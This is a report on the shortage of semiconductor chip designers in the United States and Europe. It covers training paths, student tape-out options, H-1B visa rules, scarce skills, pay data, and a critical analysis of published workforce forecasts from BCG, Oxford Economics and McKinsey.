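Universities normally waive tuition for PhD students and pay them a stipend, so the main cost is lost salary. Someone who receives a $40,000 stipend instead of a $120,000 salary gives up $400,000 over five years, before tax. For the same OpenAI job, a five-year PhD replaces at most four years of experience, so the PhD route takes at least a year longer.

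The subject of the thesis matters too. Alexander Petr of Keysight EDA, a design-tool company, told Semiconductor Engineering that most thesis work takes at least five years to reach industry. He gave the example of an analogue designer who has built terahertz amplifiers, which neither phones nor data centres currently need. A student who wants to work on AI chips would do better to find a supervisor who already works with a chip company.

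### Moving from software or another kind of engineering

People who change fields usually do best by moving to the chip job closest to their current work. Circuit-board engineers already deal with signals that interfere with one another and supply voltages that dip, so packaging is close to what they know. FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays) are chips whose logic the user can rewire, and engineers who program them already write RTL code. These engineers still have to learn about test circuits and physical design, which the FPGA's maker handled for them, and get used to hardware they can't change after it ships.

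Software engineers can write kernels or compilers for a chip with little retraining. Verification is the obvious next step, because test environments are large programs. Matthew Graham of Cadence became a verification engineer about 25 years ago because he had taken classes in object-oriented programming and the RTL designers around him didn't know how to use the new testing languages.

The nine to twelve months in the Bureau of Industry and Security survey is probably a minimum for these people, since they lack some of the theory as well as the industry experience. A part-time master's teaches the missing theory but takes two or three years alongside a job. Learning independently is much cheaper, but employers can then judge applicants only by their projects.

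### Can computer science students learn to design hardware?

Jason Cong, a computer science professor at UCLA, thinks software developers can design hardware, and has worked on the problem for about two decades. He points out in Semiconductor Engineering that the United States has about 2 million software developers and fewer than 100,000 hardware designers. Official statistics have no category for chip designers, so he combined several occupations. If even 5% of the developers could design hardware, the number of designers would double.

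Cong relies on high-level synthesis, in which a tool translates a program in a language such as C++ into a circuit. He says that after a week and a half, the undergraduates in his course can use it to design an accelerator for image-recognition networks and run it on FPGAs rented from Amazon. He wants hardware design to become as easy as writing a library for PyTorch, a popular AI programming framework.

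Anand Thiruvengadam of Synopsys agrees that such tools let people without deep hardware knowledge contribute, but he says a software engineer's training leaves out subjects such as physical constraints, timing and manufacturing. Graham expects future designers to treat RTL code the way C programmers treat machine code, which they understand in principle but rarely write. Even so, he doubts that companies could hire software engineers and have them produce hardware without any training.

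For example, suppose a small program multiplies 128 pairs of numbers. With one multiplier, the circuit takes 128 clock cycles. The programmer can tell the tool to build 128 multipliers and expect the job to take one cycle. But if all the numbers are in a memory that delivers two per cycle, the circuit gets only one pair at a time, so it still takes 128 cycles and the other 127 multipliers are wasted. The programmer has to split the data across many small memories, which nothing in the original program suggests.

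Hank Walker, another commenter on the article, takes graduate students who have to know both hardware and software. Over decades, he has found it much easier to teach software to electrical engineers than hardware to programmers. He also says that students who change subject always move from hardware to software, but this is weak evidence about difficulty because students also follow pay and job openings. His teaching experience is stronger evidence, though it comes from one person.

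Employers already hire from both computer science and electrical engineering. Petr says Keysight hires and trains computer scientists who know some electrical engineering, and also hires engineers who are good at computer science. Cong's course is good evidence that programmers can quickly learn to think about parallel circuits, which architects and RTL designers do constantly. But his students work on a chip whose transistors, wiring and clock network are already finished, so the course doesn't suggest that a programmer could learn physical or analogue design nearly as fast.

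### Moving within a chip company

People who already work at a chip company know its designs and tools, and can ask its engineers what the job is like. A verification engineer reads RTL code every day and could probably start writing it within months. Moving from verification to analogue design means learning new theory and tools, and may take as long as a master's degree.

New graduates at Arm spend two years rotating between engineering groups, working on real projects, and then choose a speciality. People who change speciality later mainly give up seniority. Expedera told Semiconductor Engineering that its junior engineers can include people who have spent a few years in another part of the industry and want a change.

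### From first year to third tape-out

The table assumes that an engineer spends one or two years on a master's and then works on one project after another, joining each at the start. It also assumes that each project lasts 18 to 36 months, the range that Krishna and colleagues give for a leading-edge chip.

| Years since starting university | Stage | What the engineer can do by the end |
|---|---|---|
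| 0–4 | Bachelor's degree, with summer internships | Write and test RTL code for a small processor |
| 4 to 5 or 6 | Master's degree | Take a small block from specification to layout |
| 6–7 | End of the first year at work | Handle part of a real block without close supervision |
| 6.5–9 | First tape-out | Recognise the problems that appear late in a project |
| 8–12 | Second tape-out | Own a block and plan its schedule |
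| 9.5–15 | Third tape-out | Judge other people's plans, and lead a small team |

Skipping the master's takes a year or two off these figures, and a PhD adds three to five years. Careers also vary more than the table shows. A physical designer who joins a project near its end may tape out a chip in the first few months, without having seen any of the decisions that shaped it. Companies cancel projects too, sometimes after two years of work.

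Training chip designers faster is hard because they learn about their mistakes so late. An architect who makes a buffer too small in the third month of a project may not find out until the chip comes back from the foundry two years later. That architect might get four such lessons in ten years, whereas a web developer can get one every day.

### How students can practise

FPGAs are the cheapest way to start. A student writes RTL code, runs it through the FPGA maker's tools and loads the result onto a board, usually within minutes. An 8-by-8 version of the example grid, with 64 multiply-add units, fits on boards that cost less than $200. Students learn RTL design, timing and debugging this way, but not physical design.

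Students can use open-source tools to take a design from RTL code to layout. Verilator simulates the code, Yosys turns it into logic gates, and OpenROAD places the gates and routes the wires between them. Since 2020 students have also had a free process design kit for a 130-nanometre process, published by Google and the American foundry SkyWater. The process is about twenty years behind the leading edge, so wire delays are much less of a problem than on an AI chip. Arm publishes complete sets of course materials on GitHub, each long enough for a university term.

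Some universities also send students' designs to a foundry. In the tape-out course at the University of California, Berkeley, students have designed a chip in one semester and tested it in a later one. They work to a fixed deadline, use blocks designed by other people, and can't correct mistakes once the design has gone to the foundry. Such a course is the closest training to the job itself, so students choosing between universities may want to ask whether they offer one.

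Students elsewhere can join a shared manufacturing run, in which many designs split the cost of one set of masks. If a run on an old process costs $400,000 and 40 designs share it, each design's share is $10,000. Tiny Tapeout, a project for students and hobbyists, puts hundreds of designs on the same chip. If 250 people split one $10,000 share, each pays $40 for manufacturing, and packaging and a test board cost more than the silicon. Each person gets room for roughly a thousand logic gates, about enough for one of the example chip's 16,384 multiply-add units.

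These runs can disappear at short notice. Efabless, the company that organised Tiny Tapeout's early runs and the free ones that Google paid for, shut down in March 2025. Tiny Tapeout carried on with other manufacturers. Anyone planning to use a shared run should check that it has a named foundry and a firm deadline. They should also allow several months for delivery, since the chips may arrive after graduation.

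### Visas and international students

According to Karsten and Koslosky, international students made up six in ten advanced-degree graduates in semiconductor-related fields in 2024. The number comes from *The U.S. Semiconductor Industry Needs Skilled Workers for Thousands of Open Jobs* (2023) by FWD.us, a group that campaigns for easier immigration. FWD.us estimated that about 5,000 of these students would graduate in the 2023–24 academic year, based on average numbers from 2017 to 2021. Its list of fields includes robotics and data processing, whose graduates mostly don't design chips, and doesn't name electrical engineering, so six in ten is only a rough guide to the share of international students in chip design courses.

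After graduating, most of these students rely on Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them work in their field on a student visa for 12 months, or up to 36 with a science or engineering degree. According to Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026), a rule due to take effect on 15 September 2026 will give student visas a fixed end date. Many graduates will then need an extension of stay as well as a work permit, and may start work late or have to stop while they wait. OPT itself could also change, since The PIE News reports that the Department of Homeland Security wrote in January 2026 that it was re-evaluating the programme.

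To stay longer, most need an H-1B, a visa for skilled workers that their employer applies for. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, and holds a lottery because demand exceeds those limits. If a graduate's chance is 30% each year, three attempts during a 36-month OPT give a 66% chance of winning at least once. If it is 15% each year, the chance over three attempts is 39%.

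New graduates who need an H-1B visa now have a lower chance of getting one because the lottery favours highly paid workers. Akin's *Major H-1B Visa Changes* (2025) describes the rule, which took effect in February 2026 and enters people on the highest of four wage levels four times and those on the lowest once. The levels compare workers with others in the same occupation and area, so a new chip designer in Silicon Valley can earn far more than most Americans and still get only one entry.

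In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for people outside the United States, so it didn't apply to most students already there. A federal judge struck the fee down in June 2026 as a tax that Congress hadn't authorised (CDF Labor Law, *$100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026), and in July an appeal court refused to revive it. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the administration renewed the fee in September even though the courts had blocked it.

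A second proposal would affect students directly. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit, on top of existing fees. According to Green and Spiegel's *DHS Proposes New $103,265 H-1B Fee*, the charge would also apply to petitions for workers already in the country, but not to those from universities and certain research organisations. The department was aiming to have the fee in place for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027, and was taking public comments until 24 September.

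Spread over the six years an H-1B can last, the proposed fee comes to about $17,200 a year, or 10% of the average engineering salary at a fabless company. Nvidia could easily afford that, but it would be a serious expense for a start-up. The first employer also risks losing the engineer to a rival, which could avoid the fee because someone who already holds an H-1B doesn't normally count towards the limit again. Large companies can instead hire the graduate at an office abroad.

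There is little direct evidence of how the fees have affected chip companies, and nobody has shown how many chip designers the new rules have kept out. Malik writes in *DHS Proposes new MASSIVE $103,265 Fee for H-1B Visa* that employers in all industries reportedly made only 85 payments of the original fee before the court ruling, which suggests that the fee deterred most employers. The chip industry depends on foreign engineers. Karsten and Koslosky cite a 2022 estimate that 22% of its engineers and software developers in the United States were not citizens.

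Even engineers who win the visa lottery may not be able to stay permanently. The United States issues 140,000 employment-based green cards a year and limits the share that goes to people from any one country, so people from India and China can wait decades. A student from either country who starts a degree now could finish designing several chips before getting permanent residence.

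## Which skills are scarce, and why are experienced designers hard to hire?

Chip companies in the United States have more trouble hiring engineers than technicians or programmers. The few published figures for individual design skills come from Europe, where the worst shortages are of senior system designers, analogue designers and security specialists. Experienced designers are hard to hire partly because they take so long to train, and partly because mistakes on a chip cost so much that companies prefer people who have already done the same job.

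### Which jobs are hardest to fill

According to Quinn, in *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*, 73% of American employers found it very hard to hire engineers, compared with 48% for technicians and 33% for computer scientists. The figures come from a 2026 workforce analysis by the consultancy McKinsey, the SEMI Foundation (the charitable arm of SEMI, an international chip industry association) and the National Network for Microelectronics Education, which coordinates training programmes.

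The "engineering roles" in this analysis span the whole American chip industry, and TechEd Magazine (2026) reports that 74% of the extra workers it expects the industry to need are in manufacturing. Many of the engineers these employers can't find would therefore run factory processes rather than design chips. The percentages are also shares of employers, so a company looking for one analogue designer may count as much as a company looking for 200 process engineers. The low figure for computer science suggests that chip companies can find kernel programmers more easily than circuit designers, although that category probably includes factory software too.

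*European Chips Skills Academy* (Cummings, 2025), a presentation on an EU-funded training project, lists the senior jobs with a "very high shortage", based on research by the consultancy DECISION Etudes & Conseil. Europe needs only about 550 system designers, 350 analogue designers and 430 cybersecurity experts a year, but companies increasingly have to look for them outside Europe. Seven master's courses with 50 students each could supply 350 analogue designers a year, but those graduates would take about a decade to become senior.

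Of the skills on that list, analogue design has the clearest evidence of a shortage. Analogue faults also came second in SemiWiki's ranking of the causes of respins, which helps explain why companies want senior people for the work. The security figure is harder to interpret, because "cyber experts" could include people who protect a factory's computer network as well as those who design a root of trust. OpenAI advertises for a hardware security architect with ten years of experience, which suggests that it wants someone rare, but this is only one advertisement.

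There are no comparable figures for verification. eeNews Europe's *ECSA releases 2025 Skills Strategy Report* lists it among the specialities companies increasingly need, based on the views of more than 130 experts, and adds that many of the hardest posts to fill combine hardware and software skills, as verification does. Siemens' *2024 Wilson Research Group IC/ASIC functional verification trend report* also raises concerns about a talent gap in design and verification, but Siemens sells tools that it says let fewer engineers do more. Siemens EDA found in 2026 that most projects were behind schedule. A lack of verification engineers could be one reason, because verification takes about half of a project's time, but late specifications and overambitious plans would also cause delays.

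The evidence that packaging skills are scarce is mostly anecdotal. Cummings lists packaging as a topic of growing interest since 2024, not as a shortage. The AMD manager who told Area Development that the company wanted more people with packaging knowledge gave no numbers. Physical design isn't on Cummings's list of critical jobs. OpenAI will consider a physical designer with a new PhD and no industry experience, so it may find that role easier to fill than security roles, or it may think newcomers can learn the work faster.

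Alexander Petr of Keysight EDA told Semiconductor Engineering that there are enough graduates in electrical engineering and computer science, but that their specialisms don't match what companies need. He blames universities for chasing fashionable topics. If he is right, persuading more students to take engineering degrees would do little to help a company that needs someone to design memory interfaces.

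### Why experience is worth so much

Suppose a respin costs $30 million and a company's current team has a 50% chance of needing one. A stronger team would reduce the chance to 30%. The expected saving is

(0.50 − 0.30) × $30 million = $6 million.

Delay can cost far more than the respin itself. If it holds up the launch by five months, and the chip would have earned $20 million in profit each month, the company loses $100 million. Reducing the chance of that loss by 20 percentage points is worth another $20 million. (This assumes that customers buy something else in the meantime. If they wait, the loss is smaller.)

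Some chips also need more than one respin. If every attempt had the same chance of working, the weaker team would need one respin per project on average and the stronger team 0.43, so the saving, excluding the cost of delay, would be about $17 million instead of $6 million. In practice, teams fix bugs between attempts, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, so the true saving would be between those two figures.

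Hiring ten experienced engineers, each paid $150,000 a year more than a less experienced one, would add $3 million to the cost of a two-year project. They would recover that extra cost by reducing the chance of a single respin by ten percentage points, even without counting the cost of delay.

A 50% chance of success is optimistic, since only 5% of the custom-chip group in the 2026 Siemens and Wilson Research survey reported first-time success. Siemens says the overwhelming majority needed several manufacturing runs. When nearly every project needs at least one respin, an experienced team is valuable mainly because it can help avoid a second or third respin.

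The survey doesn't show how much difference experience makes, so the fall from 50% to 30% is only an assumption. A finding from the previous survey, in 2024, suggests that experience may matter. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* describes the decline in first-time success as especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, such as carmakers and the largest cloud companies. The cloud companies can afford good engineers but have fewer past designs to learn from, though they may also be attempting harder chips. Harry Foster, who runs the survey, rejects the idea that a shortage of verification engineers alone explains the decline, and thinks the chips themselves have become complex in new ways.

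He and his colleagues at Siemens EDA argue that the hardest failures now come from the boundaries between teams. Two teams may each test their part against an assumption that is wrong for the whole chip, or the teams may not write the assumption down until the first silicon fails.

The example chip could easily have a fault like this. The RTL designer builds buffers for the 667 bytes that arrive from memory in each clock cycle at 1.5 gigahertz. A firmware engineer writes code that slows the clock to 1 gigahertz when the chip gets hot. The buffers and the code each pass their own tests. But at 1 gigahertz the memory delivers 1,000 bytes per cycle, and if the buffers can't pause the memory, they overflow and the chip loses data. The fault appears only after a heavy workload heats the chip, which might take seconds of real time, or billions of cycles. Few simulations run that long.

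An engineer who has spent a month tracking down a similar fault will ask about it while the team is still writing the specification, when they can fix it by widening a buffer or adding one control signal. An equally clever new graduate might not think to ask.

### The hiring loop

Many companies therefore advertise for people who have done almost exactly the same job elsewhere. Peter Kahl, who used to work at the chip companies Sipex and National Semiconductor, argues in *Experience Required* (2026) that this can make the shortage worse. Engineers acquire much of their expertise at work. An advertisement might specify a job title, a manufacturing process and a number of years, and people mostly get that experience in jobs of the same kind. If companies won't hire engineers from neighbouring fields for those jobs, the experience becomes scarcer, and companies have another reason to insist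 on it.

Suppose ten companies employ 1,000 experienced analogue designers between them. Every year 50 retire or leave the field, and the companies take on 30 newcomers. If one company raises its pay and hires 20 designers from the other nine, it ends its shortage, but the total still falls to 980 by the end of the year and, at that rate, to 800 after ten years. Even if the other companies raise their pay too, the total will keep falling until companies hire more newcomers.

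According to Kahl, companies can easily miss this because the people they turn away for senior jobs are experienced engineers whose job titles don't match. The companies see these engineers' credentials but usually don't find out how well the engineers would have done with some support.

Kahl acknowledges most of the argument's limits. The loop concerns only the hiring of experienced engineers from other fields, but companies also add to the pool by recruiting graduates and moving their own staff into new roles. A company that insists on exact experience for outside candidates may still invest heavily in its existing staff. Retraining an engineer can also create a vacancy in the industry that the engineer leaves. Most importantly, Kahl found no direct estimate of how much of the shortage the loop explains, and calls the loop only plausible and potentially important.

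A manager at Sipex transferred Kahl from an applications job, helping customers use chips, into design, and the move succeeded. This example shows that such moves can work, but not how often they do or what they cost. The essay also covers factory engineers and quantum computing, so its evidence isn't specific to AI chips.

Companies also appear to have hired fewer graduates. Klement's *The skills gap hitting the US* reports that American semiconductor employment was about 7% lower in 2022 than in 2018, while it stayed stable or rose slightly in the rest of the world, and attributes much of the American decline to reduced graduate hiring. A graduate hired in 2020 would now have six years' experience and could be applying for the jobs that companies are struggling to fill. However, these figures cover factories as well as design offices and end before the current boom in AI chips.

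Robert Boissy, the reader who commented on internships in Semiconductor Engineering, goes further and accuses American companies of training junior engineers in their overseas offices, then citing a shortage of experienced staff at home to justify bringing those engineers in on visas. He offers no evidence of how common this is, but companies with overseas offices could do it, and it would let them fill senior jobs without training anyone in the United States.

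### Why employers still want exact experience

Employers have good reasons to be cautious about hiring newcomers. A newcomer takes at least nine to twelve months to become fully useful, so someone who joins a project ten months before tape-out may be ready just as the work ends. That person also takes up a senior engineer's time when the team can least spare it. In a report about factories, Karsten and Koslosky write that the cost of training can be prohibitive for companies considering candidates without specific experience. The same problem applies to design.

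Training is also a risky investment because a rival can hire the engineer away. In the earlier example, a company spent $160,000 in salaries before it had a fully productive engineer. A rival could pay that engineer an extra $50,000 a year for three years, or $150,000 in total, and still spend less than it would have on training someone. Every company would benefit from a larger pool of designers, but each does better if the others pay for the training.

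Employers also cannot easily tell which engineers will adapt. Kahl accepts that much of what a chip designer knows is never written down, such as how devices behave in practice or which approaches have already failed. One engineering manager quoted in the McKinsey analysis called electrical fundamentals "nonnegotiable", and candidates who had worked on electrical systems, circuit boards or control systems made the move more smoothly than generalists.

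Kahl suggests giving candidates a real problem from the field they would be moving into, along with background information they couldn't be expected to know. An engineer from that field would watch how they used the information and responded to feedback, then estimate how long they would need to become independent. For example, a circuit-board engineer applying for an analogue job might get measurements from a faulty link, the specification and a page on how the circuit works. The company would later compare its estimates with what happened to improve future ones. Kahl presents this as an untested proposal, and it would take hours of a senior engineer's time for each candidate.

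The employers' case is strongest for a small team or a project close to tape-out. Anthropic's 15-person chip team, for example, may have nobody who could teach a newcomer some specialities. The case is much weaker for a company like Nvidia, which can put a newcomer on a project that is just starting. A company that leaves a post empty for nine months waiting for a perfect candidate could have spent that time training someone good.

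### What chip designers earn

Computer hardware engineers are the closest category to chip designers in US government pay data. They were the best-paid occupation in architecture and engineering in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The table's 2024 figures come from the bureau's *Computer Hardware Engineers*. Wagedex's *Computer Hardware Engineer Salary* reproduces the newer official figures for hardware engineers, and Office Blues' *Software Developers* reproduces those for developers. The last row comes from companies' visa filings, which *H1B Visa Computer Hardware Engineers Salary*, from the website America by Numbers, collects.

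| Group in the United States | Date | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware engineers, all industries | May 2024 | $155,020 |
| Hardware engineers in chip and component manufacturing | May 2024 | $162,460 |
| Software developers, quality analysts and testers | May 2024 | $131,450 |
| Hardware engineers, all industries | May 2025 | $161,740 |
| Software developers only | May 2025 | $135,980 |
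| Hardware engineers in H-1B filings | 2026 | $181,299 |

In May 2025 the median hardware engineer earned 19% more than the median software developer. The gap in average pay was only about 10%, with hardware engineers at $162,670 and developers at $148,100, because very high salaries raise the average more for developers. A very good programmer could well earn more in software than in hardware.

These figures describe chip designers only roughly. Only 21% of hardware engineers worked in the chip and component industry in 2024, and the category includes people who design circuit boards and whole computers. Some chip designers are probably counted as electrical and electronics engineers, whose median wage was $118,780. The government doesn't publish separate figures for verification or analogue design, or for people with ten years' experience. Its wage figures also leave out pay in shares,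 which can be a large part of the total at companies like Nvidia.

Google's 28 visa filings for hardware engineers listed average pay of $196,013, and those from Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company, averaged $194,717. OpenAI's average was more than twice as much, at $402,500, but it came from only four filings. The filings cover foreign workers who needed a visa, and they don't distinguish hardware engineers who worked on chips from those who worked on servers.

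High pay shows that employers value these engineers and have to compete for them, but it doesn't measure a shortage. Hardware engineers would earn more than most workers even if companies could fill every job, because most have demanding degrees, many live in expensive places such as Silicon Valley, and their employers are unusually profitable at the moment.

Rising pay is better evidence of scarcity than high pay. Median pay for hardware engineers rose by 4.3% between May 2024 and May 2025, too little to suggest a severe shortage across the whole occupation. But a shortage in the specialities that companies complain about most might not show up in that figure, because pay for a few hundred senior analogue designers could have risen by half without moving the median for more than 76,000 people.

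The hiring difficulty that companies report in surveys also depends on what they pay. A start-up that can offer an experienced verification engineer $170,000 may search for a year and report severe difficulty, while a company offering $400,000 might fill the same job in weeks. The start-up's problem is real, but it is partly a lack of money. Higher pay can solve it for one company almost at once, but producing more experienced engineers takes much longer. A student attracted by today's salaries won't have seen three chips through to tape-out until the late 2030s.

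### Retirement, poaching and departures to software

Most openings for hardware engineers come from people leaving the occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 4,700 openings a year between 2024 and 2034, or 47,000 in total, while the number of jobs grows by only 5,600. The other 41,400 openings (88%) would replace people who retire, change occupation or stop working for other reasons. That is about 4,100 people a year, or 5% of the 2024 workforce.

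Europe faces a faster loss. According to SEMI's *European Chips Skills Academy Publishes 2025 Skills Strategy Report* (2025), nearly 30% of the region's chip workers will retire by 2030, while the number of graduates in relevant fields grows by less than 1% a year. The American industry is ageing too, with a third of its workers over 55. These figures don't separate designers from factory staff. Counting retirements understates the loss to design, because the designers who retire have completed the most tape-outs and the graduates who replace them lack that experience.

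The official figures for job openings leave out moves between employers, because an engineer who goes from AMD to OpenAI stays in the same occupation. These moves don't reduce the national supply of engineers, but they can badly hurt the project that loses someone. A verification engineer who leaves eight months before tape-out knows which parts of the design the tests cover poorly. A replacement who is just as experienced but new to the project would need weeks or months to find that out.

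Competition for staff is fiercest around San Francisco. William Wang, who runs the chip-design start-up ChipAgents, told Semiconductor Engineering that hiring there is tough because of the number of competitors and the extremely high salaries. When Wang founded the company, 80 to 90% of the team came from the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he had taught for nine years. The company has since hired three senior engineers from the design-tool industry to guide the younger staff. Start-ups without a university connection face a harder choice between paying Silicon Valley salaries and hiring people who have never taped out a chip.

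The evidence that software companies attract students is stronger than the evidence that they attract experienced designers. Quinn reports that only about 3% of American engineering graduates enter the chip industry, and that software, aerospace, defence, car and energy companies all recruit from the same group. The 3% is a share of all engineering graduates, including civil and chemical engineers, so the share among electrical engineers must be higher. Many students have chosen their internships and early careers by the third year of a degree, before they know much about chips. Quinn also writes that 35 to 40% of graduates from master's and PhD programmes are expected to leave the United States. Higher pay alone can't prevent that loss while visas are hard to get.

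Wang says some of his best AI students used to join Meta, Google or Amazon after their PhDs. This is weak evidence that chip designers leave for software, since the students were AI researchers and all three companies also design chips. There are no figures on how many experienced designers switch to software each year. Verification engineers could probably switch most easily, because they already write object-oriented programs. Analogue designers have fewer options in software, so their employers may be more likely to lose them to rival chip companies or retirement than to software firms.

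Keeping people can be much cheaper than replacing them. Retention bonuses of $50,000 each for ten key engineers would cost $500,000. At $30 million per respin, the company would break even on average if keeping the team together reduced the chance of a respin by 1.7 percentage points.

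## How large is the shortage of chip designers?

According to the only detailed forecast for chip designers, the United States would need 23,000 more of them by 2030 for its companies to keep their share of the world market. If those companies lose as much of the market as the forecasters expect, the shortage falls to about 4,000. Larger published figures, such as 67,000 or 157,000, mostly describe factory workers. Employment in American chip manufacturing has been falling since 2023.

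### Where the 23,000 comes from

Palma and colleagues made the forecast in 2022 for Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies. They estimated, mainly from LinkedIn profiles, that 187,000 people designed chips worldwide in 2021, 60,000 of them in the United States.

They expected American universities to produce about 156,000 graduates a year in relevant subjects, such as electrical engineering and computer science. About 2% of them, or 3,300 a year, would become chip designers. Another 2,650 designers a year would leave: 60% of them by retiring, 23% by emigrating and 17% by changing career. Over nine years, that gives

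60,000 + 9 × (3,300 − 2,650) ≈ 66,000 designers in 2030.

BCG then estimated that American companies would need 89,000 designers in the United States to keep the 46% of world chip sales they had in 2020. That is 23,000 more than the 66,000 available. BCG calls this gap 25% in one place, as a share of the designers needed, and nearly 35% in another, as a share of those available.

BCG published the inputs to its demand model but not the calculation, so outsiders can't reproduce its figure of 89,000. BCG says demand would rise by about 50%, which means it started at about 60,000, the number of designers who already had jobs. The calculation therefore seems to assume there was no shortage at the start, although BCG writes that the industry already faced one in 2021.

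The choice of a 46% market share matters most. BCG itself expected the American share to fall to 36% by 2030, and a smaller share of the market needs fewer designers:

89,000 × 36 ÷ 46 ≈ 70,000.

The gap is then only about 4,000. Most of the 23,000 jobs would never be advertised, because a company that loses a customer to a Chinese rival doesn't look for engineers to serve that customer.

BCG could fairly reply that this gets the order of events wrong. In its model, the number of designers determines how much research a country's companies can do, and research determines their sales, so American companies would lose market share because they couldn't find enough designers. They would lose those sales even if every job were filled, and a government might reasonably care about that.

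However, BCG's figures suggest that a country's chip sales depend only loosely on how many designers it has. South Korea had only about 7,000 designers in 2021, but its companies earned $114 billion from chips. Mainland China had 52,000 designers, and its companies earned $41 billion. South Korea mostly sells memory chips, which need fewer designers for each dollar of sales. Factories, export controls and subsidies also affect market share. For estimating how many design jobs American companies will struggle to fill, 4,000 is a better guide than 23,000, although neither is precise.

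### What happens when the assumptions change

Each row of this table changes one of BCG's assumptions and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Needed in 2030 | Available in 2030 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As BCG published it | 89,000 | 66,000 | 23,000 |
| American market share falls to 41% | 79,000 | 66,000 | 13,000 |
| American market share falls to 36% | 70,000 | 66,000 | 4,000 |
| Demand for designers grows 60%, not 48% | 96,000 | 66,000 | 30,000 |
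| Productivity grows 2% a year faster | 74,000 | 66,000 | 8,000 |
| 3% of relevant graduates become designers | 89,000 | 78,000 | 11,000 |
| No designers emigrate | 89,000 | 71,000 | 18,000 |

The whole gap would close if each designer became about 3.4% more productive every year, since 66,000 × 1.034⁹ is about 89,000. This gain would have to be on top of any improvement BCG had already included. A common forecast at the time was that world chip sales would grow from $556 billion in 2021 to $1 trillion in 2030. If BCG used a similar forecast, it expected sales to grow by 80% with only 48% more designers, or about 2% more sales per designer each year. An extra 3.4% a year would therefore be demanding, though AI design tools might help.

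More graduates entering chip design could also close the gap. The field would need about 5,900 new designers a year instead of 3,300. That is only 3.8% of the relevant graduates, but the new designers would all be juniors.

The forecast also leaves out hiring abroad, which companies already do. American companies employed about 94,000 designers in 2021, and roughly 40% of them worked abroad. BCG argues that companies do their most innovative work at home, so they need to grow their American teams. Even so, a company that can't find a verification engineer in Texas can look for one in India. Hiring there would fill the company's job but leave the United States with fewer designers than BCG wants.

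BCG put the cost of closing the gap at $1 billion or more. It assumed that nine-tenths of the missing designers would need a bachelor's or master's degree, with $25,000 of student debt each, and that the rest would need a PhD programme costing $200,000:

20,700 × $25,000 + 2,300 × $200,000 ≈ $1 billion.

This works only if all the money goes to people who would otherwise have chosen another career. A loan-forgiveness scheme would probably also have to cover the 3,300 people a year who would have become designers anyway. At $25,000 each, that would add about $740 million over nine years.

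### Forecasts for the whole American industry

The figure of 67,000 comes from Oxford Economics' *Chipping Away* (2023), which the SIA commissioned. It covers technicians, engineers and computer scientists in both manufacturing and design. Oxford Economics expected the industry to grow from 345,000 jobs in 2023 to 460,000 in 2030. Companies would have to fill about 85,000 new technical jobs and replace 153,000 people who left existing ones, a total of 238,000 openings.

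To find out how many of these openings would stay empty, Oxford Economics looked at the whole American economy. It compared the number of people graduating in relevant subjects each year with the number of job openings, and found 20% too few technicians and 39% too few engineers and computer scientists. It then applied those percentages to the chip industry:

| | Openings, 2023–2030 | Share unfilled | Gap |
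|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 134,300 | 20% | 26,400 |
| Engineers | 69,000 | 39% | 27,300 |
| Computer scientists | 34,500 | 39% | 13,400 |

The forecast therefore assumes that Nvidia will have as much trouble filling an engineering job as the average American employer. Chip companies pay better than most, so they might well have less trouble, but they also compete with software companies that pay very well.

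Another weakness in the calculation for engineers is that only 38% of engineering graduates work in engineering, and Oxford Economics treats the rest as unavailable. If 62% of the graduates who stayed in the country took engineering jobs, the national gap in engineers would close without any extra graduates. The study also matches each opening with one new graduate, which Oxford Economics admits is imperfect, since one engineer may have two degrees and a technician may have none.

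Oxford Economics calculated the gap of 67,000 workers from all 238,000 openings, most of which are to replace people who leave. The gap is 28% of those openings, but Oxford Economics also compares it with only the industry's new jobs and describes it as 58% of them. Natcast, which helped to launch a workforce centre with a planned $250 million from the Department of Commerce, described all 238,000 as additional workers, even though most would be replacements.

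The study doesn't give a separate gap for design, but its assumptions allow an estimate. Oxford Economics assumed that technicians hold half of manufacturing jobs and no design jobs. It forecast 42,600 new technician jobs, so manufacturing accounts for 85,200 of the 114,800 new jobs, leaving 29,600 for design. If design's share of replacements matches its share of existing jobs, design would have about 31,000 openings for engineers and 24,500 for computer scientists. With 39% of those openings unfilled, the gap would be about 22,000.

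The Oxford Economics figure is very close to BCG's 23,000, but mostly by coincidence. It counts failed attempts to hire over eight years and includes people who write design software. BCG's figure compares the workforce in a single year with the number needed to defend a market share. The SIA was also involved in both studies, paying for one and co-writing the other.

McKinsey's 2024 forecast is even less informative about designers, because it doesn't count those at fabless companies. Wiseman, Jay and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap*, predicted a shortage of 59,000 to 146,000 engineers and technicians by 2029. They used staffing ratios to estimate that the new American factories companies had announced, which would process 2.9 million wafers a year, would need 107,000 workers between 2020 and 2029. Counting replacements for people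 who leave, the total was about 190,000, including 164,000 from 2024 onwards.

The high and low ends of the range depend on government training programmes. Without them, the industry would be short of 77,000 engineers and 69,000 technicians. If the programmes trained 100,000 technicians and tripled the number of relevant engineering graduates, the industry would have enough technicians but still be short of 59,000 engineers. Both estimates assume that companies build all the factories they have announced.

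Wiseman and colleagues also estimated that only about 1,500 engineers join the American chip industry each year, while BCG estimated that 3,300 people join chip design alone. BCG's figure is higher partly because it includes computer science graduates, but the two estimates are still hard to reconcile. If only 1,500 people a year became designers, the design workforce in BCG's projection would shrink to about 50,000 by 2030 instead of growing to 66,000.

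The newest and largest forecast is in the *National Landscape Analysis* of July 2026, the McKinsey study that also includes a survey of employers about hiring. Quinn reports that it forecasts the industry will need 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030 and find about 62,000, a shortage of 127,000. The high estimate of the shortage is 157,000, which probably leaves out the 31,000 or so of those 62,000 workers who are supposed to come from government-funded programmes.

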